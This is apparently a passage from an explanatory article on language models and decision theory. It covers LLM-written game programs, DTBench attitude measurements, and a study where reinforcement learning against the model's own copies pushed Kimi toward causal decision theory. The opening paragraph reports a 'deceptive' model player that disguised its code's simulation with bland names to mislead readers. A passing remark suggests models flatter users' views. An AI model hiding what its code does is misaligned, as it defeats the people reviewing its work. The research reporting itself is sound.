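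The same players also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains a point for any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. In one match, a deceptive player planned to simulate its opponent's next move while making the code look like a slightly improved version of a simple rule. It told the programmer to give the helper functions bland names and never to mention simulation. A reader who skimmed the program would have underestimated it, even though every line was visible.

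Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, the model of evolution described earlier, to see which objectives would last. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising players took over the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. They are stable against the other two objectives, whereas a true program equilibrium must be stable against every program a player could submit.

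In a further test, closer to the idea behind CliqueBot, the researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that compare the two players' code and cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of these programs, written without coordination, cooperated in 85.5% of moves over twenty rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two CliqueBots written separately would have defected throughout. However, the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and playing tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive, so it is hard to tell how much of this cooperation came from reading code.

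In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the objective and often the method. The models showed they could turn a strategy into a working program, which many people in 2013 could not do. The experiments don't show whether the models favour any particular decision theory.

### What models say about decision theories

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions, now called DTBench, that separates knowing a theory from agreeing with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Of these, 407 test capability, for example by asking what evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends in a given case. They have correct answers, which a second expert checked, and guessing scores 40%. The other 130 test the model's own attitude, for example by asking whether it would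 take one box.

Models that did better on the capability questions were also more likely to favour taking one box, as *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts. That post retested the models of early 2026 and found the combination in its title. They took one box in Newcomb's problem but smoked in the lesion case, as functional decision theory (FDT) recommends. (A thirder is someone who answers "one third" to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability.)

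In a follow-up to DTBench that compared more models, the correlation between capability and favouring EDT over causal decision theory (CDT) was 0.8 overall, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude to a story after adjusting for how well it understood that story, so understanding a case better isn't the whole explanation. The models may also have picked up the preference from their training text, perhaps from LessWrong itself, but nobody has settled the matter.

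A model's answer also depends on how the question is asked. One experimenter found that Anthropic's Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. A sceptic suggested that models' answers reflect what the user seems to want to hear, and that anyone who asks about FDT is probably a fan of it.

Some of the questions also measure attitude badly. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a post about another Claude model, includes an example in which an assistant notices that a training program will make an AI agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give it. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times.

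### Training a model against its own copies

Changing a model's behavior and then asking for its opinions tests more directly how the two are connected. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a study from August 2026, did this with Kimi K2.6, a later version of the model in the program games. It used reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well.

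The model read short stories in which it faced another instance of itself. In one, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each must either hold its price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets nothing. If only one slashes, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The stories avoided words such as "prisoner", "twin" and "Newcomb", but the model reliably recognised the dilemma. In one answer from early in training, it worked through the dominance argument for slashing, then decided that an identical copy would make the same choice, and held its price.

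For each story, the model produced sixteen answers. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other fifteen. Training then made an answer more likely if its grade was above the group's average and less likely if it was below.

This rewards defection however much the model cooperates. Suppose it cooperates 90% of the time and the group is very large:

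- a cooperating answer earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average;
- a defecting answer earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8;
- the group's average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.9.

So defecting answers become more likely and cooperating ones less likely. In a group of sixteen with these payoffs, a defecting answer always scores about 1.13 more than a cooperating one, whatever the mix of answers. If all sixteen cooperate, every grade equals the average and nothing changes, even though everyone is doing well. The model's average score therefore fell during training. Like the dominance argument, the method compares two acts while holding everyone else's act fixed.

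*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a theoretical result about this tendency. In many such problems, algorithms that learn how valuable each action is can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT. Kimi's training instead adjusted the chance of each answer directly, but by the calculation above, it also favours CDT behaviour. The new question was whether the model's opinions would change to match its behaviour.

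The model's attitudes shifted somewhat towards CDT after training. The researchers asked for its favourite decision theory 1,000 times, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only three of the 24 were about Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts and three were abstract, so the change extended well beyond the kind of story used in training.

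After training, the model still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly, and any drop was hard to distinguish from chance. It knew about as much decision theory as before but acted differently and gave different opinions. This is good evidence that understanding a theory doesn't determine whether a model acts on it or endorses it. In the LessWrong post, a player first understands a theory, then wants to follow it and finally learns to, but here the training changed the behaviour and the endorsement came afterwards.

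The new opinions were not very consistent. Before training, the model never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and after training it agreed 18 times. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. LessWrong users mostly recommend cooperating, and the model tended to reason its way to agreeing with them. On another question, which mentioned that LessWrong users overwhelmingly take one box, still only 25.4% of answers favoured CDT after training, up from 11.8%.

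Part of this has a simpler possible explanation than a change of philosophy. Most writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma associates CDT with defection, so a model that has learned to defect may be more likely to use the CDT label. Some readers also argued that an FDT player should defect in this training, because the grades reward doing better than one's own copies.

EDT doesn't clearly recommend cooperating here either. Two instances of a model have the same probability of cooperating, but each makes its own random draw. With these payoffs, an evidential theorist cooperates only if the probability that both instances make the same choice is above 3/4, compared with 5/6 under the standard payoffs. Suppose the model treats every frequency of cooperation from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Its own cooperation then raises the probability that its copy cooperates to 2/3, which is too low. If it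 knew its own frequency, its choice would give it no new evidence about the copy. EDT would recommend cooperating if the model were sure that it always makes the same choice but didn't yet know which choice that is.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment that made the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies will train their models on anything so close to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents might push models towards CDT much more weakly, although there could be far more of that training, and further training might easily override the effect. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice. Outside the training stories, they measured only the model's opinions, so they don't know whether it would defect more often in unrelated decisions.

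Other ways of training would favour cooperation. If both players received their combined score, mutual cooperation would earn 2, a single defection 1 and mutual defection nothing, so each would always score higher by cooperating. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that training could also give the two copies the same random draws. They would then always act alike, so cooperating would earn 1 and defecting nothing, and the usual argument that reinforcement learning favours CDT would no longer hold.
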